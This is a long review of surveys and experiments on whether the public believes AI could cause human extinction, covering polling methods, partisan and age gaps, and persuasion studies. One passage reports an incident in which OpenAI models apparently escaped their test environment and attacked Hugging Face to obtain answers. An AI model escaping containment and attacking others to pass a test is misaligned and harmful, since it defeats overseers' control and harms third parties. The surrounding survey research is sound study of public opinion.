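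So general worry about AI probably rose that month, while people's expectations for their own daily lives hardly changed. The two are compatible, since someone can start to fear for humanity without expecting worse from the chatbot they use at work. It is still unclear whether belief in extinction jumped in September. The 63% in Politico's poll is 18 points higher than the 45% in YouGov's April poll, but the polls asked different questions, which could explain most or all of the gap.

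*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, but people can want this without expecting a catastrophe.

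All the extinction figures above are American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the September warnings, but "impact" covers jobs, schools and other things, so the result can't be compared with the American answers on extinction. If the absurdity heuristic is a general human habit, it should reduce belief to a similar degree in every country. A pollster could check this by asking YouGov's extinction question, with the same answer options, in a dozen languages.

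### Who is worried

The answers by political group are the hardest to explain with any theory of neglect. In 2023 American conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 concern was 17 points higher among liberals. Polls of subgroups are noisy, but the change among liberals was 19 points. Even if each YouGov poll had included only about 275 liberals, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about eight points.

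Biases such as the absurdity heuristic and normalcy bias are supposed to affect everybody. They might explain why concern is low across the whole population, but they can't by themselves explain why it rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. The threat also didn't become less strange to liberals than to conservatives, since both had the same films and chatbots and, in September, the same warnings from executives.

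The gap also opened before September. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 people in February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In YouGov's April poll, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said they were concerned about advances in AI. The shift among Democrats is even clearer in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans.

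The most obvious explanation for the reversal that Rutgers found is that people base their view of AI partly on their view of the government. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and sided with the companies that wanted to build fast, so Republicans who trust him have a reason to think the danger is exaggerated, and Democrats who don't trust him have a reason to suspect it is understated. In the October poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. The explanation fits the timing of the reversal, but nobody has tested it with an experiment, for instance by telling only some people that Trump opposes a slowdown and then asking everyone about extinction.

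Americans are more divided by party over how serious the risks of AI are than over whether it could destroy humanity. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans and 45% of independents. Public First found that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. The 17% who thought it "almost certain" included equal proportions of both. The two groups differed more on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured.

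A defender of the theory of neglect could reply that the biases affect everyone, but how strongly depends on a person's politics. Gilovich's point about welcome and unwelcome conclusions would predict this. A claim that calls for more regulation is unwelcome to many conservatives, so they would hold it to a higher standard. That is plausible, but politics would then explain the gap, rather than the biases. It also doesn't explain why conservatives worried about AI as much as liberals did in 2023, even though regulation was no more popular with conservatives then.

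Younger people are more worried than older people. In April 2023, 60% of American adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Concern about nuclear weapons or a world war did not vary with age. Part of the gap comes from younger people's greater pessimism about humanity's survival, as 30% of the under-30s thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group. Older people may also be more skeptical because they have lived through several failed predictions of doom, or they may have trouble imagining a kind of danger that did not exist when they were young. The polls don't distinguish between these explanations.

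People who say they know more about AI are more worried. In YouGov's poll at the end of 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about it were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. This resembles Field's finding that the least worried experts were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. But YouGov's respondents rated their own knowledge, and someone who has read a lot of alarming articles may feel well informed. Working in the technology industry seems to matter less. In the February and March 2026 poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in it were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of the whole sample.

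### What is left of the prediction that few will believe

Some versions of the prediction are wrong, at least in the United States, including the boldest, that most people would say AI could never wipe out humanity. When given that option, 10% of respondents chose it in 2023, and 7% saw no risk in 2026. Even counting everyone who skipped the question in Politico's poll as a disbeliever, the total would be only 22%.

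YouGov has never found that more than half of Americans are concerned about extinction, but some of the others are unsure rather than unconcerned. In April 2026, 45% were concerned and 38% were not very or not at all concerned. Only 16% were not at all concerned.

It is more plausible that the strangeness of the idea lowers people's estimates without taking them to zero. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 20% might put it at 3% because it sounds like a film, and still say she is somewhat concerned. Survey questions with answers such as "moderate" can't measure this effect, because nobody knows what she would have said if the idea had seemed ordinary.

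The polls also bear on the no-precedent discount, because YouGov asked about nine ways in which humanity might end in April 2023. The shares who were at least somewhat concerned were:

| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
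| Alien invasion | 25% |

None of these threats has ever ended humanity, but people evidently don't discount them all equally for lacking a precedent. The four that worried people more than AI have all done damage on a smaller scale that people alive today remember or have seen on the news: two atomic bombs, two world wars, COVID and a run of record heatwaves. Of the five that have not, AI worried people most. This is roughly what we would expect if people judge a catastrophe by smaller events of the same kind, as they seem to do when judging whether strange events are possible. The discount is also much milder than the one Yudkowsky described among people living on flood plains.

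The order changes a little when people rate likelihood instead of concern. An act of God seemed at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity to 62%, compared with 44% for AI, presumably because of religious belief rather than any precedent. Alien invasion came last on both lists, at 25%. It has featured in at least as many films as killer machines have, so its place in science fiction can't be the whole reason it ranks so low.

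The social version of the absurdity heuristic predicts that people admit to less worry when an interviewer is listening. A comparison of two pollsters doesn't support this, since Quinnipiac, which traditionally polls by telephone, found more concern than YouGov, which uses web forms. This is weak evidence, because they asked different questions five months apart. A better test would ask two random groups the same question in the same week, one online and the other by phone.

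## What the poll numbers measure

In the spring of 2023, the share of Americans who thought AI could wipe out humanity was 4%, 22%, 46% or 87%, depending on the question and on which answers count as belief. Opinion can't have moved that much in two months, so most of the spread must come from the questions.

Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) summarizes two of the think tank's polls, of about 2,400 American adults each. Another figure comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The Observatory has asked the same open-ended question of about 300 Americans at a time since December 2022. The remaining figures come from YouGov.

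| Question, April to June 2023 | Pollster | Answers that could count as belief |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these is most likely to cause human extinction? | Rethink Priorities | 4% picked AI |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Name three events that could cause extinction within 100 years | Existential Risk Observatory | 12% named AI |
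| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% at least moderately likely |
| How likely is AI to end the human race? | YouGov | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| How concerned are you that it will? | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | Rethink Priorities | 59% agreed |
| What is the chance, in per cent, of extinction from AI by 2100? | Rethink Priorities | 87% gave more than zero |

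### "Concerned"

The word "concerned" mixes how likely extinction seems with how bad it would be, and, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, it can also cover how anxious people feel. People who report only how bad it would be raise the figures, since nearly everybody thinks human extinction would be very bad.

The threats that concern the most people are not always the ones that the most people think likely. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, more people thought an asteroid likely to end humanity than thought AI would, yet more were concerned about AI. Concern also differs from everyday worry. When Rethink Priorities asked that month how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, only 28% said a fair amount or more. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and this expectation predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did.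 Some people who tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction may therefore be expressing a general dislike of AI.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), a comparison of surveys for Our World in Data, describes the 73% who said they were concerned in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll as people who "believe there is a risk". This slightly overstates the result, because someone who puts the risk at one in a million could reasonably say they are somewhat concerned, given what is at stake. But someone who found the idea ridiculous would probably answer "not at all" concerned, so a high level of concern is weak evidence against the absurdity heuristic.

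### "Likely"

People can disagree about what "likely" means, and polls that set no time limit add to the confusion. YouGov's question had none, so its respondents could have been thinking of events centuries away. When Rethink Priorities set limits, 9% of respondents called extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov also offered the option "somewhat likely", which may sound weaker than Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely".

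The most common answer on Rethink Priorities' scale was "not at all likely". The June report gives the share who chose it as 66% without stating the time limit, though the figure fits the 10-year question better. When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample in June for a percentage chance by 2100, the mean was 26%. Together, these results seem to show that Americans both rule out extinction and give it about a one-in-four chance.

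The different time frames explain part of the contradiction. Suppose a respondent thinks AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity in any given decade. She could fairly call extinction "not at all likely" in the next ten years. But over the roughly 7.7 decades from 2023 to 2100, the chance grows to 1 − 0.98^7.7, or about 14%, so she could give both answers without contradicting herself.

So a majority answering "not at all likely" doesn't mean that most people dismiss the idea as absurd. If the phrase meant "impossible", roughly two-thirds of the June sample should have answered 0%, but only 13% did.

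### Percentages

Most of the remaining contradiction comes from using the mean. The median answer in June was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Rethink Priorities itself cautioned that the average could mislead.

The published figures imply that the upper half's mean answer was somewhere between 41% and 52%. The overall mean of 26% is the average of the two halves' means, so those two means add up to 52%. The lower half included the 13% of the whole sample who said zero, and everyone else in it said at most about 15%, so its mean was at most about 11%.

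The made-up set of 100 answers below has the same mean, median, most common answer and share of zeros as the survey.

| People | Answer | Points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 14 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| 14 | 50% | 7.0 |
| 16 | 80% | 12.8 |
| **100** | | **26.1** |

Here the answers of 16 people account for almost half of the mean. If all 16 had said 1%, the mean would have been about 13%. Answers from the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were also skewed, with a mean well above the median.

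The June answers seem to fit the weak form of the absurdity heuristic, in which strangeness only lowers people's estimates, better than the strong form, in which it makes them rule the event out. The strong form predicts many zeros and then a gap, but the most common answer was 1%. However, many people write 1% when they mean "practically never", because it is the smallest whole number above zero, so some of these answers may also fit the strong form.

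An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the way the question is asked greatly affects the answer. In its public survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample some examples of long odds, such as a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". The median was then one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the first estimate and 100 times lower than the chance of dying from lightning.

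The examples may have lowered the answers, just as a percentage scale may raise them by making people think of numbers between 1 and 99. Most respondents probably had no settled number in mind. People can cite the odds as evidence for the absurdity heuristic or the percentages as evidence against it, but neither format is very reliable by itself.

Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* covers a survey of about 5,600 Americans in early 2025. The share who worry at least a fair amount rose to about 44%, but the report contains no new extinction percentage. The 26% and 15% are therefore more than three years old and predate most people's experience of capable chatbots.

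### Choosing from a list

In April 2023, 42% of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, 8% chose a pandemic and 4% chose AI. These figures count only first choices. Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 20% chance of ending humanity will choose it whether they give AI a 19% chance or none. AI could be many people's second choice without the poll showing it, as a discussion of the results between the researchers and a reader made clear.

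YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 American citizens each choose up to three causes in mid-August 2025. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Robots or AI came next with 16%, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. In June, 43% had told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. AI's figure was therefore 27 points lower in the multiple-choice format, less than two months later.

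The list helps test the absurdity heuristic because it included two disasters that almost everyone finds silly, a zombie apocalypse (3%) and an alien invasion (2%). If the public put killer machines in the same class, AI should have scored about as low, but it scored about the same as a natural disaster. This is some of the better evidence against the strong form of the heuristic, although AI might still have scored 30% if it had sounded more ordinary.

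Lists also distort comparisons between groups, because each item a person chooses leaves fewer choices for the others. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, whereas later polls that asked about AI directly found Democrats more worried. Republicans may have had more choices left for AI, since 12% of them chose climate change, compared with 56% of Democrats.

### Naming risks unprompted

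People are least likely to mention AI when a poll asks them to think of the risks themselves. For Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), 1,452 British adults wrote down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its sorting. About 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI.

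A year earlier, YouGov had given Britons a list and let them choose up to three items, and 17% picked AI. Almost all of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three risks without a list, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average, so Rethink Priorities' figures should be higher. Its figure for climate change was higher, at 58% compared with YouGov's 38%, but its figure for AI was lower by nearly half.

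Rethink Priorities offered two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The second explanation is the social version of the absurdity heuristic. The survey does not provide evidence to distinguish between the two.

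An earlier question bears on the second explanation. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents had said they thought so themselves. If the guesses were accurate, some respondents were hiding their own views, as the social version predicts. But the social version also predicts that people underestimate how much others worry, and if the 9% figure is accurate, these guesses were too high. People may also just be bad at guessing what a population thinks.

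Newer unprompted figures for the United States have risen sharply. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to name three possible causes of human extinction and counts those who include AI, robots or computers. Their share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each wave surveyed only about 300 people, from a website whose members sign up to take surveys, so any one figure could easily be off by five points, but chance alone would rarely produce the latest ten-point rise.

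An AI catastrophe now comes to mind far more easily, but the people YouGov asked about it in April 2026 were no more concerned than those it asked three years earlier. Unprompted answers mostly measure how easily people recall a risk. A low figure is therefore poor evidence for the absurdity heuristic, because people who have never thought about AI and people who have considered the risk and found it absurd would both fail to mention it.

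### Agreement, guesses and jokes

Some poll answers have little to do with belief because of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities showed people a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When asked about it, 59% said they agreed with the statement and 58% said they supported it. The similar results show that the choice of verb makes little difference, but they can't reveal agreement bias because both questions presented the same statement. To measure the bias, a pollster would have to show half of the sample a statement that the risk does not deserve such priority.

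The early 2025 survey contains a hint of agreement bias. On average, respondents agreed both that AI poses a significant danger and that ethical problems matter more than speculative harms. Those who agreed more with one statement tended to agree more with the other. Rethink Priorities attributed this to a broad unease about AI, but people who tend to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern. That tendency can't explain all the answers, though, since respondents leaned slightly against a third statement, which favoured speeding up AI development. Agreement bias makes the public look more alarmed than it is, so polls that ask for agreement understate any effect of the absurdity heuristic.

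Middle and "don't know" options affect the totals as well. In a Pew Research Center survey that Roser compares with others, 37% chose a middle answer between excitement and concern. Without such options, people with no view have to make one up. In YouGov's extinction list, 10% said they didn't know. People who find a claim absurd usually say no, so a large undecided share is slight evidence against the absurdity heuristic. It could equally mean that the undecided have never thought about the matter.

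Careless answers distort small percentages the most. Suppose one respondent in ten clicks at random. On a question where half of the options count as concern, these people add five points, but removing them still leaves a result of 46% at 46%. On a question that asks for one of five causes of extinction, they add two points, so if 4% of all respondents chose AI, only about 2% of the careful ones did. Roser left out all polls of self-selected online panels to avoid such errors, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew, which recruits its panel at random, put the figure at 3%.

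Rethink Priorities, YouGov and the Observatory all survey panels that people sign up for. Rethink Priorities removed people who failed attention checks, which helps to filter out careless answers. The 3% for zombies in August 2025 also suggests that joke answers didn't add much to AI's 16%. But the figure for zombies was 6% among under-30s and 0% among people aged 65 and over. For AI, the figures were 21% and 11%, so joke answers might account for a good part of that age gap.

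Random answers can especially distort questions that ask for a percentage, because random numbers between 0 and 100 average 50. In the discussion of Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a researcher from the group recalled also asking for extinction probabilities and finding that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI.

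Other people type 50% to mean "no idea". If a tenth of the June 2023 sample did so, their answers contributed five percentage points to the mean of 26%, and the mean among everybody else was about 23%. Before answering, respondents to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, read that 50% means an event is as likely as not. That may not help, since a person with no idea might sincerely think the chances are even. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used a better method. They asked the audience of a talk at Harvard for a probability and then, separately, for their confidence in it, which helps distinguish a firm 50% from one that means "no idea". Counting the "no idea" answers as estimates makes the public seem to take the risk more seriously than it does, which again hides any disbelief.

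### Which format tests the heuristic best

The absurdity heuristic is about probability, so the best test is to ask people for a probability by a fixed date. The answer options should include "impossible", "don't know" and several odds below 1%, such as one in a thousand and one in a million. No published poll quite does this. YouGov's April 2023 question on likelihood came closest, since it offered "impossible" and covered nine possible causes, but it had no date or small odds.

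Asking about several causes of extinction lets pollsters compare the answers about AI with the others. Rethink Priorities suggested this in 2023. If people who could have chosen "one in a million" still called extinction by AI impossible more often than extinction by asteroid, a plausible reason would be that extinction by AI seems strange to them. They might also have a sensible argument, so the pollster should ask them why.

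## Why people reject the risk, and what changes when they hear the case for it

In 2023 Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 American adults the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents, recruited through the survey site Prolific, said whether they agreed and briefly explained why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the replies of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted these replies into themes and another checked the sorting. A reply could count towards several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

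| Reason for disagreeing | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI isn't capable enough | 5.0% | 17 |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 |

Only ten people, less than 1% of the sample, dismissed the risk as science fiction or said that films had frightened everybody else. This probably understates how many found it ridiculous, because the researchers classified replies by what they explicitly mentioned. One person called the risk "really far-fetched" and another wrote of "catastrophic fairy tales", but the researchers put both replies in the "control" category because they also argued that AI is only a machine that humans program.

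It is harder to tell whether the 80 people who said that AI wouldn't cause extinction found the idea absurd. Some gave reasons, such as one who saw more danger in governments using the technology on their own people. A bare denial could come from the absurdity heuristic or from an argument that the person didn't write down. Even if all 80 found the idea absurd, they and the ten who mentioned science fiction would make up at most 8% of the sample, somewhat below the 13% who gave extinction a probability of zero in June 2023. A few of the people who agreed with the statement may also have been disbelievers, whom this study would miss.

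Most of the 123 people who thought other problems mattered more did not deny that a catastrophe could happen. Many compared AI with nuclear war or pandemics, probably because the statement itself made that comparison, and others brought up climate change. The younger half of those who disagreed gave this reason more often (43%) than the older half (28%). A person can believe in the risk and still rank it low. Jain found that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, although over a quarter thought extinction from AI likely.

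The people who said "not yet" mostly judged future AI by the AI they knew. One couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Rethink Priorities observed that many respondents went straight from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry now". That conclusion depends on further assumptions, such as that AI won't soon become capable of it or that people would have time to react. Someone can overlook those assumptions without finding the idea of an AI catastrophe strange.

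Those who trusted in human control gave checkable reasons. They said AI only does what people program it to do, or that companies already control it because they can filter out illegal content. One admitted to not fully understanding AI and didn't see why people couldn't just shut the computer off. This is an argument from incredulity rather than a sign of the absurdity heuristic.

### Whether these are the real reasons

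Rethink Priorities warned that people may not know why they disagreed and may have made up a reason when asked. Suppose a woman's first reaction to the statement is that it's silly, but she writes "Nuclear war is more important" because that's easy to write and sounds more considered. Her answer would then appear in the table under other problems, with no sign of the absurdity heuristic. She might also have several reasons, each enough on its own to make her disagree, so answering the one she wrote down wouldn't change her mind.

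But people who know the subject well give similar reasons. In Field's survey of AI experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% thought people could always turn off AIs that behave badly. Philosophers have worked out fuller versions of such objections. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) evaluates three. One is that there would be checkpoints at which people could intervene, and another is that talk of extinction distracts from other harms. Hoes and Gilardi did not find this distraction in the headline experiments of *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. So disbelief isn't in itself a sign of bias. A better way to find out what lies behind it is to give people the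 case for the risk and see whether they change their minds.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote the book with Yudkowsky, whose blog post introduced the absurdity heuristic. Soares presented the case for 13 minutes, then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, followed by the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

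Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after, and 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered both times. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and people chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range.

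The median exaggerates the change. It is the middle of the 89 answers, so it jumps 20 points when that answer crosses 60%. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

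Sensible people would do this with or without a bias, because those who already know the arguments have taken them into account. Newcomers and experienced people gave similar estimates before the talk, which is more informative. If AI catastrophe sounds absurd until people get used to it, the newcomers should have given lower estimates at that point.

But people who found the book's title ridiculous probably didn't attend. The audience's median estimate at the start was 50%, compared with 15% in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of the public and 5% among AI researchers, although the questions differed. The event is therefore weak evidence of how disbelievers respond to the case for the risk.

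The arguments may also not explain all of the change. The study had no control group, such as a similar audience who heard a talk about something else. People who have just heard a speaker predict disaster may feel they should give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped to write the study. The second poll came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the newcomers' new views lasted.

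### Experiments with shorter arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory ran an earlier before-and-after study with 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50, each of which read an article or watched a video about the risk. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. This study had no control group either. The Observatory didn't measure how long the change lasted, but it cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist.

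AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, included a control in its survey *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. People estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. One of the eleven was the control. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

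In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average after the real arguments. People found the dummy argument more compelling than most of the real ones, although it was among the worst at raising estimates. A pollster therefore can't assume that a small rise after a real argument came from its content.

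In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. AI Impacts called the exercise "small and scrappy", but if a few lines of rebuttal can reverse the effect, most people's estimates are probably not very firm in either direction.

The ranking of the arguments partly fits the absurdity heuristic. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Stranger arguments, about AI as a rival species or as a competent agent with bad goals, ranked lower. The differences were small, though, and other explanations are possible.

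The argument from expert opinion, that experts put substantial credence (for example 5%) on human extinction, did worst. The median respondent had started at 11%, and one reader suggested that people moved towards the experts' number. If so, they responded reasonably, and a figure meant to alarm them reassured them.

In the first half of 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned American adults to read one of five packets of articles. After people who did badly on a reading test were excluded, 97 remained who had read excerpts about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. There was strong evidence that these readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The questions closest to AI catastrophe were about loss of control, for instance whether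 humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI, and the data were too weak to show whether answers to these had changed. Despite the random assignment, Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so this part of the experiment has the same weakness as the Harvard poll.

The other 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", and others gave the same facts in plainer terms. The wording made little difference to any of the answers, including those about loss of control. This is close to the comparison of sober and strange wording that would reveal the absurdity heuristic, but neither kind of explanation argued that AI could end humanity, so readers had no absurd conclusion to reject.

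Experts' views hardly changed in Field's survey, which also assigned readings at random. The four readings were an excerpt by Stuart Russell about the danger of misaligned AI, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about other new technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements about AI safety before and after reading.

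Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the emotional scenario had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. Field took this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews. That may be right, but only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, so each text had about 22 readers and the study could have detected only a large effect. Some of those who objected to a reading criticized its evidence, saying for instance that it extrapolated naively from a graph.

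### An incident instead of an argument

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans recorded their reactions to scripts about AI. The July script said that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The July test took place weeks before the blunter warnings of September.

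For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a group of OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them during a test and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said participants no longer treated future catastrophe as implausible fearmongering.

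This is what Goulding and colleagues' work on possibility would predict, since participants seem to have become more willing to believe in an AI catastrophe after hearing about a smaller case of AI escaping control. It also fits the no-precedent discount. But Engagious didn't assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the risk sounded like Hollywood. There were also few participants, and the aim was to find messages that would build support for regulation.

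### How strong can the heuristic be?

If one talk can change people's minds, the absurdity heuristic can't be very strong in them, and they can't have been treating strangeness as proof that a catastrophe is impossible. But most people in these studies changed their estimates little or not at all, so it is harder to say how much the heuristic was affecting them.

We can use odds to roughly measure the effect of strangeness. The woman who puts the risk at 3% because it sounds like a film would otherwise put it at 20%. Her odds are 3:97 instead of 20:80, so strangeness has divided them by about eight. A talk that removed all of the strangeness and did nothing else would multiply her odds by about eight. The observed changes were far smaller. If we treat each group's average as one person's estimate, the Observatory's articles and videos multiplied the odds by about 1.6, the Harvard event by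 1.3 and AI Impacts' arguments by less than 1.1.

So either the risk's strangeness was lowering estimates only a little, or the arguments did not make the risk seem much less strange. The Harvard data slightly favour the first explanation, because people who started with low estimates were no more likely to move than anyone else. Engagious' results favour the second for conservatives, who resisted the warnings but then responded to an actual event. None of these studies followed up with its participants, but an experiment could settle which explanation is right by randomly assigning disbelievers to read an argument, an account of an incident or an unrelated text, and asking for their estimates again a month later.

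Changing people's estimates may not change what they want done. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be around 30%, or about eight times the odds, before preventing it became the very highest priority. People's views on how much extinction matters compared with other issues were also hard to shift by reasoning. This may be part of why warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, as Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

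## Science fiction: does it discredit the risk or make it familiar?

Of the 342 people who told Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the statement on extinction, only ten mentioned science fiction. Films could still influence people who never mention them, and there are two opposing theories about how.

One theory is that people find the risk less believable because it resembles films, an example of the absurdity heuristic. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, which reports on focus groups about AI in medicine, quotes a participant who probably first came across AI in films starring Arnold Schwarzenegger, the actor who played the robot assassin in *The Terminator*, and so took it for "a fantasy world".

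The rival theory is that films make the risk familiar. No AI catastrophe has happened, but most people can picture one. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, and in *The Matrix* (1999), machines have enslaved it. People who use the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, may count fictional examples.

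If films discredit the risk, people who watch a lot of science fiction should believe in an AI catastrophe less than other people do, and reminding people of a film should lower their estimates of the risk. If films make the risk familiar, the opposite should happen. Reminders are the better test because researchers can assign them at random, whereas people choose their own films, and someone who already worries about machines may seek out stories about them. But a reminder may have no effect simply because most people think of the films without one.

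### Experiments with film references and humanlike language

Campaigners against weapons that attack without a human decision call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons have accused the campaigners of using popular culture to scare the public. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a May 2013 YouGov survey that used that phrase with some Americans and "fully autonomous weapons" with others. The label didn't make people more afraid or change their support for a ban, and Carpenter concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear the public already had. The survey's margin of error was 3.6 points, so if each wording went to half the sample, it could have missed a difference of up to about seven points.

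Carpenter and a fellow political scientist, Kevin Young, then ran a fuller experiment with 1,000 Americans, which they summarised on the website Good Authority. They asked everyone which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, which put the films in their minds, and half afterwards. Neither the order nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

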